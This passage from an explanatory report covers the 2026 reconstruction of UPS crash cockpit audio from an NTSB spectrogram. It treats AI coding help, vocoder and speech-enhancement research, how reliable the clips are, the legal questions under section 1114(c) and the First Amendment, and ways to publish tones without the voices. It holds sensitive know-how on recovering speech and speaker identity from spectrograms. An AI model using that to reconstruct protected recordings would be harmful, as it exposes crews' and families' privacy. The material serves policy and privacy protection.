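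Press descriptions were often too vague to tell these techniques apart. The headline of Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026) could refer to any of them, though the article is more specific, mentioning "software and AI tools". *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* (Smits, 2026), published on an aviation enthusiasts' site, first says that nobody fabricated the clips from scratch, then calls them "fabricated" and "synthetic". It also says the NTSB warned that the clips falsely claimed to capture the crew's last exchanges, but the agency's notice contains no such warning.

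The case belongs in a database of AI incidents because AI helped people who lacked the relevant skills write the reconstruction program. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, includes the case in its database for a different reason. Its machine-written entry, *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), justifies the inclusion by calling the reconstruction "a form of computational image recognition and signal processing". That description is too broad, because it would also make a 1984 program that ran the Griffin-Lim algorithm AI.

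### Was the technology new?

Homendy blamed "emerging technology" for the reconstructions, and an NTSB spokesperson said nobody had known they were possible. Critics pointed out that the algorithm dates from 1984. Jalopnik acknowledged that modern tools make the job easier, but said the real issue was that the NTSB had not considered the possibility.

A commenter on *NTSB Wants PDF Removed After It Exposed Final Cockpit Audio*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, pointed out that films have long carried their soundtracks as images beside the pictures. Someone replying to the NTSB notice on X recalled seeing an intern decode speech from a waveform on a business card in about 1990. These examples refute the spokesperson's statement, as worded, that nobody knew audio could come from a picture. But recovering sound from a waveform is easier because a waveform preserves timing that a spectrogram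 loses.

Another Slashdot reader cited a 1958 machine by Daphne Oram that turned drawings into sound, but someone objected that the drawings controlled a musical synthesiser and were not spectrograms. The pattern playback, a machine built about a decade before Oram's, is a much closer precedent because it scanned spectrograms and played them as sound. A commenter also linked to ARSS, a program from about 2008.

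The critics are right that the method was old, but its age does not show how likely people were to use it. Without a coding tool, a person had to know the method existed, find or write the software, and work out how to extract numbers from a coloured, labelled picture. One Slashdot commenter said AI had merely made "data preparation and coding a bit less work". That may be true for an audio engineer, but McElhone probably would never have started the job without AI. Claburn, who mocked the word "emerging", also accepted that machine learning had lowered the technical barriers.

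McElhone's ten minutes is his own estimate, and he was already used to writing code with AI. People who tried and failed also had less reason to talk to reporters. Even so, his account describes a change that makes publishing spectrograms riskier. The risk is small if only a few specialists can reverse an image and none of them has much reason to, but much larger if anyone who reads a post about the image can try it the same evening.

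Homendy's phrase is therefore fair only if she meant how easy this is to do, rather than the method. The spokesperson's statement is harder to defend because the NTSB employs engineers who make spectrograms. Those engineers may have known that the images lacked phase and assumed that this made them safe to release, but nobody at the agency has said so publicly.

### What learned models can add

When the magnitudes are accurate, a learned model improves only modestly on the old algorithm. *EffVOC* (Shi, Welker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on recordings of eight English speakers whose voices were not in the model's training data. Both methods started from complete magnitudes, measured in 20-millisecond slices that overlapped by three-quarters. For each method, eight listeners rated each of 160 files on a five-point scale.

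At 16,000 samples a second, the original recordings scored 4.20 on average, the best learned models 4.17, and Griffin-Lim 3.95 after 100 rounds. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, Griffin-Lim scored 4.34, slightly above the largest version of the researchers' own model (4.31) but below DiffPhase, another learned model (4.49). Griffin-Lim fell far behind only in a version for live speech, which scored 2.44 and has to produce sound within 20 milliseconds, a limit that doesn't apply to someone working from a finished picture.

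In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) measured how much speech an eavesdropper could recover by intercepting data from a sensor they were designing to listen for signs that an office is occupied. In one test, they took 100 detailed spectrogram frames a second from 200 audiobook excerpts and used a trained decoder to convert them into a standard spectrogram. They then ran 60 rounds of Griffin-Lim to produce audio, which they gave to a speech recogniser. The recogniser identified 94.3 per cent of the words, compared with 94.5 per cent from the original audio.

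Chae and Son also trained a program on labelled speech from 40 people. It identified the right speaker from new spectrogram frames 98.2 per cent of the time. They then replaced each second's 100 frames with a single summary containing the average and spread of the levels in each frequency band. The recogniser recovered only 0.8 per cent of the words from these summaries, but the program still identified the speaker in 97.8 per cent of the test utterances, probably because a person's pitch range and timbre change little during a sentence.

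Blurring a spectrogram in time can hide the words while leaving enough of the voice to identify the speaker, so an image from which nobody can recover a sentence may still contain personal information. Elliott and Theunissen found the reverse when they also removed detail across frequency.

Both 2026 studies used clean speech recorded close to a microphone. The UPS crew were speaking over an alarm in a damaged aircraft, and the people who reconstructed their voices had to read the magnitudes from a published image of the spectrogram. The UPS clips were therefore probably less faithful than the audio reconstructed in the studies.

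A learned model is more tempting but less trustworthy when the magnitudes are damaged. *BridgeVoC* (2025) describes a model that generates speech from spectrograms. The model beat its rivals on most measures, but not on word errors. The paper calls this an "inherent inconsistency" between reproducing the sound accurately and preserving what was said.

Someone might also use speech-enhancement software to clean up a noisy, echoing reconstruction. Besides filtering out noise, generative enhancement tools produce new speech based on what they learned in training. *PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 1,000 audiobook clips with added noise, about half of which also had added reverberation. The table shows the results. Software calculated all the scores, including the word errors, which came from a speech recogniser. Voice similarity compares each result with the clean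 original.

| Version | Sound quality | Word errors | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 3.26 | 2.6% | 1.00 |
| Noisy clip, untreated | 1.44 | 14.4% | 0.77 |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 2.62 | 9.9% | 0.80 |
| StoRM | 2.55 | 45.9% | 0.63 |
| FlowSE | 1.74 | 30.1% | 0.57 |
| LLaSE-G1 | 3.17 | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 4.09 | 21.3% | 0.60 |
| PASE, the researchers' own tool | 3.09 | 7.5% | 0.80 |

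The speech recogniser made more word errors on audio processed by four of the five generative tools than on the untreated noisy clips. Adobe's commercial product scored higher for sound quality than the clean original, yet the recogniser made about 50% more errors on its output than on the untreated clips. Listeners could easily trust such a clip because it sounds clear.

Researchers call these faults hallucinations. *AuraSE* (2026) defines them as fluent output that changes the words or the speaker's identity, and reports that all three main families of generative enhancement tools can produce them. PASE shows that better design can reduce the problem, but *StuPASE* (Rong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says that achieving high quality without hallucination "remains a challenge".

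These experiments tested speech enhancement, not the reconstruction of audio from spectrograms, so their error rates do not apply directly to the UPS clips. They do show the danger of judging a reconstruction by how good it sounds. The clip CNN described had noise and echoes, but a cleaner version would not necessarily have been more accurate.

### Checking the clips

The NTSB notice called the clips "approximations", which is the most accurate official description of them. Homendy also called the posts "manipulated", but gave no example of an alteration. That word is reasonable if she meant that people had processed the agency's data, but misleading if she meant that they had changed what the pilots said. Godlewski's headline and Smits's article both use "fabricated", which would suit a synthetic voice but not sound computed from the image.

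Anyone with the docket could check a clip against the transcript for the words, their order and roughly when the crew spoke them. They could also check some of the other sounds, because the NTSB published the frequency and starting time of the unexplained ringing, and Inman had said that the repeating bell lasted until the end of the recording.

The ringing is useful for checking pitch. If someone misread the frequency axis by 10 per cent, a voice at 120 Hz might come out at 132 Hz, and the pilot might sound tenser than he was. The same mistake would move the ringing from 6.35 kHz to almost 7 kHz, which anyone measuring the clip could spot. A more thorough check would compare a new spectrogram of the clip with the NTSB's picture. Large differences could reveal sounds that someone had added or removed, but a close match would not show that the picture had captured everything in the recording.

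One Slashdot commenter said that the audio matched the official transcript, but did not describe a test. Listening while reading the transcript would be a poor test, because people find it easier to hear words in blurred speech when they already know what to expect. A better test would be to ask someone who had not read the transcript what they heard. Software can also make mistakes. Chae and Son found that their recogniser produced long passages of made-up text when the speech was unintelligible.

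Another commenter suggested looking for older reconstructions that did not match their transcripts, an understandable idea after the omission in the Delta 1141 transcript. Without the original recording, the public could not tell what caused a mismatch. The NTSB removes names, expletives and irrelevant remarks from transcripts, so an extra word in a clip could be one the NTSB legitimately cut, a suspicious omission or an error in the reconstruction.

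Tone is even harder to check, because the transcript contains so little of it. Manley's impression of a calm crew may well be right, but it came from the reconstructed audio, not the recording, and that audio cannot prove it. The pace of the crew's speech and the pauses between words probably survived well. Loudness is less reliable, because a shout beyond the top of the colour scale is reconstructed only at the scale's maximum, which makes the speaker sound calmer. Smearing can also hide a tremor or a sharp breath, and added echo may make an ordinary voice sound distressed.

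### How an inaccurate clip can do harm

An inaccurate clip can still do harm. If an enhancement tool changed "left" to "right" in a pilot's remark about a failed engine, listeners would hear what seemed to be the pilot's own voice naming the wrong engine, and a pilot who died in the crash could not correct them. The transcript might show the mistake, but people often share clips without the transcript, and many listeners would trust the audio more.

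The law forbids the NTSB from playing the recording to settle whether a clip is accurate, and nondisclosure agreements would bind the outside specialists who had heard the original. The agency could say that a clip was wrong, but the more precisely it explained the error, the more it would reveal about how the crew sounded. A family upset by a false version might have to choose between leaving it uncorrected and having the NTSB describe the true one.

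A misleading clip could also affect the investigation. The NTSB did not expect to have answers until about a year after the hearing, so people had plenty of time to settle on an explanation based on a misheard word or a frightened tone. Investigators have the original recording and do not need the clip, but they also depend on witnesses' accounts, and a witness who had heard the clip might remember events differently.

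The reconstructed audio could also mislead outsiders who wanted to help identify the ringing. Enhancement software is designed to keep speech and remove everything else, so it might remove the ringing as noise. The clip would then be easier to listen to but useless for investigating the ringing, which had led the NTSB to make the spectrogram.

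## Whether the publication broke the law, and whom the law binds

Manley later said in a video that his post on X had suggested the NTSB had "accidentally released cockpit audio recordings", according to Michigan Public. If he was right, the agency broke section 1114(c), which forbids it to disclose any part of a cockpit recording to the public. Whether he was right depends on whether a picture computed from a recording is part of the recording. A separate question is whether the ban also binds the people who turned the picture into sound and posted it. No court or inspector general is known to have ruled on either question, and no legal commentator appears to have analysed them in print, so any answer has to rest on the statute's wording and on rulings in other cases.

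### Is a spectrogram part of a recording?

The best argument that a spectrogram counts as a recording rests on what the picture contains. A digital CVR stores sound as numbers. If the NTSB had printed all those numbers in a PDF, few people would accept that it had kept the recording secret. A spectrogram shows different numbers, computed from the original ones and drawn as colours. It leaves out phase, but an MP3 file also leaves out much of the original sound, and people still call it a recording. Reversing a spectrogram does require estimation, which playing an MP3 does not, but the estimates from the UPS image were good enough to reconstruct the pilots' voices.

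The rules on video offer weak support for the view that publishing the spectrogram broke the law. Their exception for still images suggests that any image taken from a recording needs an exception, and there is none for images made from sound. But the NTSB could not have published a video frame without an exception because a frame is part of the video itself. A spectrogram is a graph of measurements, so it may not need one.

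Written descriptions of video are a better comparison. They contain none of the footage, yet Congress listed them under the heading "Exception", which suggests that the ban would otherwise cover them. However, the same paragraph requires the NTSB to publish the material listed there, so Congress may have included descriptions to compel their release rather than because it thought the ban applied.

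Paragraph (3) is just as ambiguous. It preserves the NTSB's freedom to refer to recorder "information" in safety recommendations, and the agency would hardly need that permission if the ban covered only the audio itself. But Congress used the broad word "information" there and the narrower "recording" in the ban, so it may have meant two different things. Legislators also add clauses simply to remove doubt, and neither inference is strong.

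The ban's purpose more clearly supports keeping the image secret. Congress let the public read the crew's relevant words but not hear their voices, and an image from which the voices can be reconstructed defeats that arrangement just as a leaked tape would. In the Challenger case, Ginsburg wrote that when the government withholds only the non-verbal content of a file, a court must consider what new information releasing that content would reveal. His example was a report whose picture might be exempt from disclosure even though its text was not. Under that approach, a judge would ask what the UPS image revealed beyond the transcript, which would include the crew's tone.

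But Ginsburg was interpreting FOIA's exemption for personal privacy, which does not use the words "part of a recording". Robreno's ruling on the passenger's phone video is a closer precedent, because he was interpreting the cockpit ban itself and relied on its purpose. A judge who agreed with his critics at Notice & Comment would start with the ban's wording and might decide that a graph is not a recording.

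### The arguments for publication

Section 1114(c) names recordings and transcripts, and a sound spectrum study is neither, because it is an engineer's analysis. That is a good defence of most of the study, including its measurements and conclusions, which resemble the spoken description of the bell that Inman gave to reporters. The same argument is a poor defence of the spectrogram image, because the NTSB could not publish an audio clip attached to the study by calling the whole document an analysis.

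Subsection (a), the general rule in favour of release, helps even less. It applies "except as provided" in subsection (c), so a judge would first have to decide what the ban covers. It also concerns material "submitted or received" by the NTSB that somebody has requested. NTSB staff made the spectrogram, and the agency published it without waiting for a request. A court might well treat a staff report as "submitted", but subsection (a) would still not have required the NTSB to put the spectrogram in the docket.

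The NTSB's past practice is a stronger point in its favour. It has published spectrograms since at least 2002, and Congress amended the section in 2018 without objecting. Courts sometimes give weight to an agency's long and consistent reading of a statute. But the practice counts as a reading only if someone at the agency had considered the issue, and according to its spokesperson, nobody had. Nothing suggests that Congress had considered it either.

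The detailed UPS image was probably part of the recording, because it held enough of the sound for strangers to play some of it back. A court could reasonably disagree. A graph is not a recording in ordinary English, and a judge might also worry about what else the argument would cover.

### Resolution and what the agency knew

The NTSB published the starting time and main frequency of the unexplained ringing, and anyone with free audio software can generate a tone from those two facts. If every document that allows some reconstruction counts as part of the recording, the agency could publish hardly any findings from a CVR. But if only playable audio counts, it could publish a perfect copy of the pilots' voices as an image.

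A test based on resolution would avoid both results. An image would count as part of the recording if it preserved enough detail for someone to reproduce a recognisable piece of the sound. If the aim is to protect the crew, it makes sense to treat a very coarse image differently, because it reveals few words.

The test fits the wording less well. The NTSB reads the ban as covering all cockpit audio, including engines and alarms, so it should not matter whether an image contains speech. Even the Flight 587 spectrograms, which stopped at 100 Hz, might allow somebody to reproduce a recognisable rumble. This broad reading is hard to reconcile with the agency's long practice of publishing spectrograms. The agency could argue instead that the ban protects only conversation, but then it would have no statutory reason to withhold a clip of the bell.

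A court applying a resolution test could count only what the image itself preserves and ignore any speech that a learned model adds. This would limit the risk that a lawful image becomes unlawful when someone invents a better method of reconstruction. The UPS image would have failed that test on the day the NTSB published it, because a method from 1984 could already turn it back into audio.

The agency's ignorance should make no difference to whether it breached the ban, because the statute forbids disclosure whether or not anyone intends it. An official who covers a name in a PDF with a black box but leaves the text underneath, where readers can copy it, has still disclosed the name, though by mistake. Ignorance matters more to how much blame the staff deserve. It also affects how to judge what the NTSB did next, because leaving similar images online after 21 May would have meant knowingly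 taking a risk. The spokesperson told Skores that the agency was checking its files for other threats to privacy "now that we understand the possibility" of reconstruction.

### What would follow from a breach

Probably very little would happen to the NTSB if the publication broke the law. Section 1155 of title 49 sets civil penalties for breaking certain rules on aviation investigations, including one that stops lawyers from soliciting a crash victim's family in the first weeks after an accident. Section 1114 is not on the list, so these penalties do not cover an official who publishes a pilot's voice.

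Congress has protected trade secrets more firmly than cockpit recordings. Under a separate criminal law, section 1905 of title 18, a court can fine or imprison a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority. Section 1114(c), which covers cockpit recordings, contains no penalty of its own and gives nobody a right to compensation.

The NTSB could still discipline its staff, and congressional committees could demand an explanation. A pilot's family could also try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful action by federal agencies. A judge might then order the NTSB to keep the image offline. But the act does not provide damages, and the order would not remove copies others had already made.

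### Members of the public and parties to the investigation

A summary at the top of FLYING's article states that using AI to reconstruct cockpit audio "violates federal law". Section 1114(c) does not support this. Its ban applies to "the Board", and it has no clause about people who receive, reconstruct or share a recording. Congress wrote a wider rule when it wanted one, for foreign investigations, but even that rule covers only other agencies and not the public. In 2000, when NBC broadcast the leaked recording from the Cali crash, the NTSB's chairman responded with criticism, and section 1114(c) gave him no power to do more.

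People who take part in an investigation have additional duties. Company and union representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, in which they promise to follow the agency's procedures and confirm that they are not there to prepare for litigation. Federal regulators' representatives do not have to sign. Participants may not share information with anyone outside the investigation, including colleagues, without approval from the investigator in charge. That limit normally ends when fact-finding is complete, but parties may not comment publicly on the possible cause until the Board adopts its final report.

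Section 831.13 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations also bars participants in an investigation from releasing information about the accident before the NTSB does, unless the investigator in charge approves. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* tells companies not to describe the "final moments" before a crash. At the start of an investigation, the investigator in charge warns everyone that unauthorised public discussion is a "serious infraction". The usual sanction is removal from the investigation, which matters to a manufacturer that wants to know early whether its product failed, but not to an outsider who was never part of the investigation.

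A Boeing engineer who reconstructed the UPS audio at home would not have released secret information by using the spectrogram, because the NTSB had already made it public. But posting the clip with remarks about how the crew handled the emergency could still break the rule against public comment. A member of the CVR group could break that group's nondisclosure agreement, which covers everything on the recording, merely by confirming that a clip sounded right.

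Manley's followers had no such duties unless they were also participants, and nobody has reported that any of them were.

### Florida Star and information released by mistake

Section 1114(c) does not bind the public, so anyone seeking to punish the people who posted the audio would need another law and would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989).

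In October 1983 a woman, whom the Court referred to as B. J. F. to protect her privacy, told a Florida sheriff's department that a stranger had robbed and sexually assaulted her. The department left a report with her full name in a pressroom open to reporters. A trainee from the *Florida Star*, a weekly newspaper in Jacksonville, copied the report, and the paper printed her name against its own policy. A man then called her mother and threatened to rape B. J. F. again. B. J. F. moved and sought police protection.

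Florida law prohibited publishing a sexual offence victim's name in the mass media. B. J. F. sued the department and the newspaper. The department settled for $2,500, and a jury ordered the newspaper to pay $75,000 in compensation and $25,000 in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall applied a rule from an earlier case. When a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish its publication only if the punishment is narrowly tailored to serve an interest "of the highest order". Marshall thought the government could have protected B. J. F. in less drastic ways, such as removing names from reports before releasing them or compensating people when it failed to. If publishers could not rely on official releases, they would have to search each one for facts that officials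 should have left out, and some would censor themselves.

The sheriff's department had broken its own duty to keep the name secret, but Marshall held that this did not make it unlawful for the newspaper to receive the name. He called the department's mistake inadvertent but did not suggest that this excused it. This gives some support to the view that ignorance would not excuse the NTSB for breaching its own duty.

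The UPS case is similar in most respects. The NTSB held sensitive information that it was legally required to protect, and it released some by mistake. People downloaded a public file without breaking into anything. The crash was plainly a matter of public significance. Marshall considered the subject of the newspaper article as a whole, without asking whether the public needed to know B. J. F.'s name. A court that took the same approach would not ask whether the public needed to hear the pilots' voices.

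The main difference is that anyone could read B. J. F.'s name in the police report, while nobody could hear the pilots by looking at the spectrogram. Marshall said it did not matter that the newspaper had added its own words to turn the report into a story, but computing sound from a picture is a bigger step. He also reasoned that when officials release something without qualification, they imply that others may publish it. The NTSB implied this about the picture, but it had long insisted that cockpit audio was confidential, and anyone who had read its 21 May notice knew that it objected to the reconstructions.

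This difference probably would not change the result. People often learn new things by making calculations from public data, and a court would be reluctant to treat that as unlawful acquisition when no statute forbids it. Marshall's main point also applies, because the NTSB could have protected the pilots' voices by publishing a coarser image or none at all.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, accepted that a state cannot expect the press to guard secrets that officials make no effort to protect. But Florida had made an effort, and he thought a single mistake should not leave the victim without compensation from the newspaper. Someone could argue the same about the NTSB, which uses locked rooms and numbered notes. But White's view lost, even though the harm in that case was far greater than in the UPS case.

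### Bartnicki and information that someone obtained illegally

The newspaper in *Florida Star* got its information directly from the government. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered information obtained through a crime. In 1993 an unidentified person intercepted and recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during pay negotiations. One of them talked about going to school board members' homes to "blow off their front porches". The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio commentator, who played it on air.

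Federal wiretapping law prohibits people from disclosing a call if they have reason to know it was intercepted illegally. The Supreme Court accepted that Vopper had broken this law but ruled, again by six votes to three, that the First Amendment protected him. He had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public issue. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it.

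People who shared the UPS clips are in a stronger position than Vopper because nobody tapped a call. According to the ruling's text on FindLaw, the wiretapping law protects spoken conversation only when the speaker reasonably expects that nobody will intercept it, and pilots know a cockpit recorder is running. It would also be a stretch to call it interception when someone runs a calculation on a published picture months after the conversation. Even if the NTSB broke the law by publishing the image, the people who shared the clips had no part in that decision.

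*Bartnicki* offers less protection to someone who did the reconstruction, because it protected people who had not extracted the private conversation themselves. In an article on newsgathering, the Media Law Resource Center (2012) drew three considerations from the case: how invasive the method was, what part the publisher played in it, and how newsworthy the result was. A person who reversed the spectrogram and posted the audio played the leading part in obtaining it. But the method was much less invasive than a phone tap, and no law prohibited it. The lack of a prohibition should matter most, since the Court distinguished Vopper from someone who had committed a crime.

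A lawyer for the families would start with Justice Stephen Breyer's separate opinion, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined. Vopper would have lost without their votes. Breyer supported what he called a "narrow" holding, limited to lawful conduct by the broadcaster and a matter of "unusual public concern", in that case a threat of violence. The UPS audio contained no comparable warning, and the transcript had already made the crew's relevant words public.

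### Privacy and approximate sound

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Bartnicki*, thought the ruling would discourage private speech by millions of people who communicate electronically, according to *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, an online article from Middle Tennessee State University. Pilots could make a similar complaint and add that they cannot choose to work without a recorder. Their relatives have an interest too, as Johnson recognised in the Challenger case even though NASA had already published a transcript.

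Judges still use her reasoning. The Justice Department's *McWatters v. ATF* (2024) summarises a FOIA ruling on a man's request for a recording of a fire from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). He argued that experts could use it to scrutinise the official investigation. The judge, Tanya Chutkan, compared the sounds with those on the Challenger tape and found that the disputed moments would add little to the public's understanding of the ATF's work. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the ATF had released all of the recording except a segment containing human sounds. McWatters appealed, arguing that there was no privacy interest in any of it.

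These cases show that judges take the sound of a dying person's voice seriously, but they concern what the government must hand over. Someone who loses a FOIA case goes without the record, while someone who loses a case like *Florida Star* has to pay damages for publishing, so the First Amendment requires a stronger justification. The Supreme Court called the privacy and safety of rape victims "highly significant" and still ruled for the newspaper. The pilots' privacy interest in their tone of voice probably would not count for more. Congress has also weakened the privacy argument by leaving broadcasters free to play a leaked cockpit tape. The newspaper won in *Florida Star* partly because the state's law punished the mass media but not people who spread a victim's name by other means.

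The rule in *Florida Star* protects truthful information, and the reconstructed audio was only approximate. A person who posts a clip and calls it a reconstruction is truthful, even if the sound is poor. The defence is weaker for someone who presents the clip as the original recording, or who uses enhancement software that changes a word. But a misleading clip is not automatically unlawful. The usual remedy for a damaging falsehood is a defamation suit, and in most states nobody can sue for defamation of the dead.

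Inaccuracy also weakens the privacy complaint, because a clip that sounds less like the crew reveals less about them. If the NTSB argued that the clips were too inaccurate for the image to count as part of the recording, it could hardly also claim that they exposed the pilots' real voices. But even a poor imitation of a dead relative's voice can be painful for a family to hear.

### What the families could claim

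A family's most obvious claim under state law would be for invasion of privacy. Someone who sues over the publication of private facts must usually show that a reasonable person would find the publication highly offensive. The claim generally belongs to the person whose life was exposed and ends when that person dies, but some courts let relatives sue for the invasion of their own privacy. In 2010, for example, a California appeals court allowed the family of Nicole Catsouras, who had died in a car crash, to sue two highway patrol officers accused of emailing photographs of her body. Those officers had allegedly leaked images they could access through their work, whereas the people who posted the UPS audio started from a public file.

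The families could also sue for emotional distress, but the First Amendment limits these claims when the speech concerns a public issue. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the father of a dead Marine who had sued people for picketing near his son's funeral.

Many states also let an estate control the commercial use of a dead person's name or likeness, and some, including California and Tennessee, protect the voice too. Kentucky's statute, in the state where the UPS aircraft crashed, covers the names and likenesses of public figures for 50 years after death. An airline pilot is probably not a public figure, but another state's law might apply if the pilot lived elsewhere. Because these laws mainly stop people from making money from a person's identity, they might help against a company that used a pilot's voice in an advertisement, but much less against someone who posted the clip for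 free or a news programme that reported on it.

A claim against the government would also be difficult. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the United States is liable for its employees' negligence only where state law would make a private person liable, so breaking section 1114(c) would not be enough by itself. Marshall wrote that once the government has released private information, victims must hope it will be willing to compensate them. B. J. F. got $2,500 from the sheriff's department.

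### Must platforms remove the clips?

The NTSB could only ask X and Reddit to take the posts down, because section 1114(c) gives it no authority over websites. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts generally may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so a family would usually lose a suit against X for hosting a clip. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether it includes state laws on a person's name and likeness, so an estate might be able to sue on this narrow ground.

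Federal copyright law gives platforms a strong incentive to remove material at a copyright owner's request. The NTSB could not use that law for the spectrogram, because works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States. Whether anyone owns the copyright in a cockpit recording is unclear. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove certain intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover cockpit audio.

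Both companies were free to leave the clips up or to remove them under their own rules, which they could do because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private websites. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them. Homendy's public appeal was persuasion, and the NTSB does not regulate either company.

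## How the NTSB responded and how the gap could be closed

The day after posting its notice, the NTSB reopened most of its dockets but held back 42 investigations for review. By 30 May 2026 the UPS docket was public again and 41 dockets were still under review, spokesman Peter Knudson told NPR in a story published by Michigan Public. The number under review had fallen by one in eight days, and that one may have been the UPS docket. It is unclear from Knudson's statement whether the spectrograms went back online with the rest of the file.

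The NTSB said in its notice that it would "examine the scope of the issue and evaluate solutions". It settled the scope quickly, since the 42 dockets are a small share of an archive that covers thousands of investigations. The solutions are less clear, because Knudson said the agency had "evaluated additional safeguards" but named none. No later count of the dockets or new policy on publishing spectrograms has come to light, so the status of the last 41 as of December 2026 is unknown.

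The agency also asked X, Reddit and other platforms to take the audio down, as Skores reported, and Homendy called the posts "disgusting". Neither X nor Reddit appears to have said publicly how it responded. Takedowns could only have removed public posts, and anyone who had saved the PDF could make another reconstruction.

Pilots' unions have apparently made no public statement about the UPS spectrogram, but their earlier positions suggest what they might say. ALPA opposed 25-hour recorders partly on privacy grounds. In an objection quoted by the travel blog One Mile at a Time, the union began by pointing out that "current law requires the NTSB to protect the privacy of the data". Congress required the recorders anyway in 2024, on existing aircraft as well as new ones, according to the NTSB, which had lost cockpit audio to overwriting in 14 investigations since 2018. The union's members will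 therefore depend on that legal protection for many more hours of conversation.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants crews to keep a control for erasing the recording. It cites recordings that reached the media after the crashes of American Flight 965 and Brazil's GOL Flight 1907. Only pilots who survive an incident can erase a recording, but if they stop trusting the NTSB with recordings of their voices, investigators may lose the audio that longer-running recorders should save.

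There is no known bill to amend section 1114(c) either, although Congress was working on an aviation safety bill at the time. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* on 17 November that negotiators had agreed to make airliners carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. They were responding to 50 recommendations the NTSB made after a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Senator Ted Cruz expected the bill to pass by the end of the year. Funk does not mention cockpit recordings, but a clause on them would be reasonable, since the original ban was part of an insurance bill.

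### Showing the tones without the voices

The NTSB can change what it publishes without waiting for Congress. Its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) is guidance, and staff may depart from it when an investigation requires. The agency could add a step for approving images, and it has several ways to make an image safer to publish. The unexplained UPS tones are a good test of these methods because one, at 6.35 kHz, lies well above the main range of speech and the other, at 2.1 kHz, lies inside it.

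The surest method is to publish no spectrograms of cockpit sound and to give the findings in words and numbers. Nobody can recover a pilot's voice from the frequency and starting time of a tone. But readers would then have to trust that investigators had measured the right tones and had not missed a third, which is harder to do when the investigators cannot explain the sound.

Cutting the frequency range would lose less useful information. A spectrogram that started at 5 kHz would show the higher tone from beginning to end and leave out most of the energy in speech, including everything a telephone carries. Some traces of the crew's speech would remain, because the hiss of an "s" is strong at these frequencies. Someone who converted the image back into sound would probably hear ringing and scattered hisses, with few if any recognisable words.

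However, the 2.1 kHz tone would be missing, and so would anything at about 4.2 kHz. An engineer would want to check that second frequency because, if the two known tones are the first and third multiples of one basic frequency, the second multiple would fall there. Some electronic tones contain only odd multiples, so the absence of a tone there would be a clue to the kind of source, though a weak one in a noisy cockpit.

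The NTSB could show the lower tone in a strip from 2.05 to 2.15 kHz. That is narrower than the gap between the pitch stripes of a typical male voice, so the strip would contain at most one of them at a time. It would still reveal when somebody was talking and roughly how the loudness changed, though this is much less than the full voice. Wider strips would reveal more.

Another method is to blank out the passages where someone speaks and leave the rest in full detail. Staff would have to find those passages on the recording, because the published transcript omits whatever the directors cut. They would also have to blank out breaths and cries. Each blank needs a small margin, since a 64-millisecond slice includes sound from up to 32 milliseconds on either side of its centre.

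Blanking works well when a crew says little. In an emergency, the crew may hardly stop talking, and the blanks could cover much of the 25 seconds that investigators wanted to examine. Blanking only the frequencies below 5 kHz during speech would be better, because the higher tone would remain visible throughout and the lower one would appear in the pauses.

A coarser image can also help, but only if the NTSB removes the right detail. Speech can still be recovered from a fairly blurred image, so halving the size of a large one may achieve very little. The tones lasted about 25 seconds, so one column per second would be enough to show them if the frequency steps stayed fine. With 513 rows, a 30-second image would then have 15,390 values, compared with nearly a million in the detailed version described earlier.

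Each column should average many short slices from its second of sound. Using longer slices instead is not safe if they still overlap heavily. In Chae and Son's experiment, one-second summaries hid almost all the words but not the speaker's identity. The names of a crew killed in a crash usually become public anyway, and relatives could not hear a familiar voice in 30 columns of averages.

Analysts would lose precise timing. The click on the Atlas Air recording would have disappeared into a one-second column, and the start of the UPS ringing, which the NTSB timed to a tenth of a second, would have been harder to pinpoint.

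The NTSB could go further and average the whole 25 seconds into a single curve of strength against frequency. A steady tone would form a peak at its frequency, while a voice, which keeps changing frequency, would spread into a broad hump. No algorithm could recover a sentence from this curve alone, because the average would be the same whatever order the slices came in. But the curve would also no longer show how the ringing rose and fell, which an engineer might want to compare with the aircraft's speed or engine power.

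| Published material | 6.35 kHz tone | 2.1 kHz tone | What remains of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements without an image | As numbers | As numbers | Nothing |
| Spectrogram above 5 kHz | Visible throughout | Missing | Hisses |
| Strip from 2.05 to 2.15 kHz | Missing | Visible, with interference from voices | Timing and rough loudness |
| Full range with speech blanked out | Visible between remarks | Visible between remarks | Timing |
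| One averaged column per second | Visible, but start time vague | Probably visible | Few or no words, some traits of the voices |
| One average of all 25 seconds | A peak | Probably a peak | No words, perhaps faint traits of the voices |

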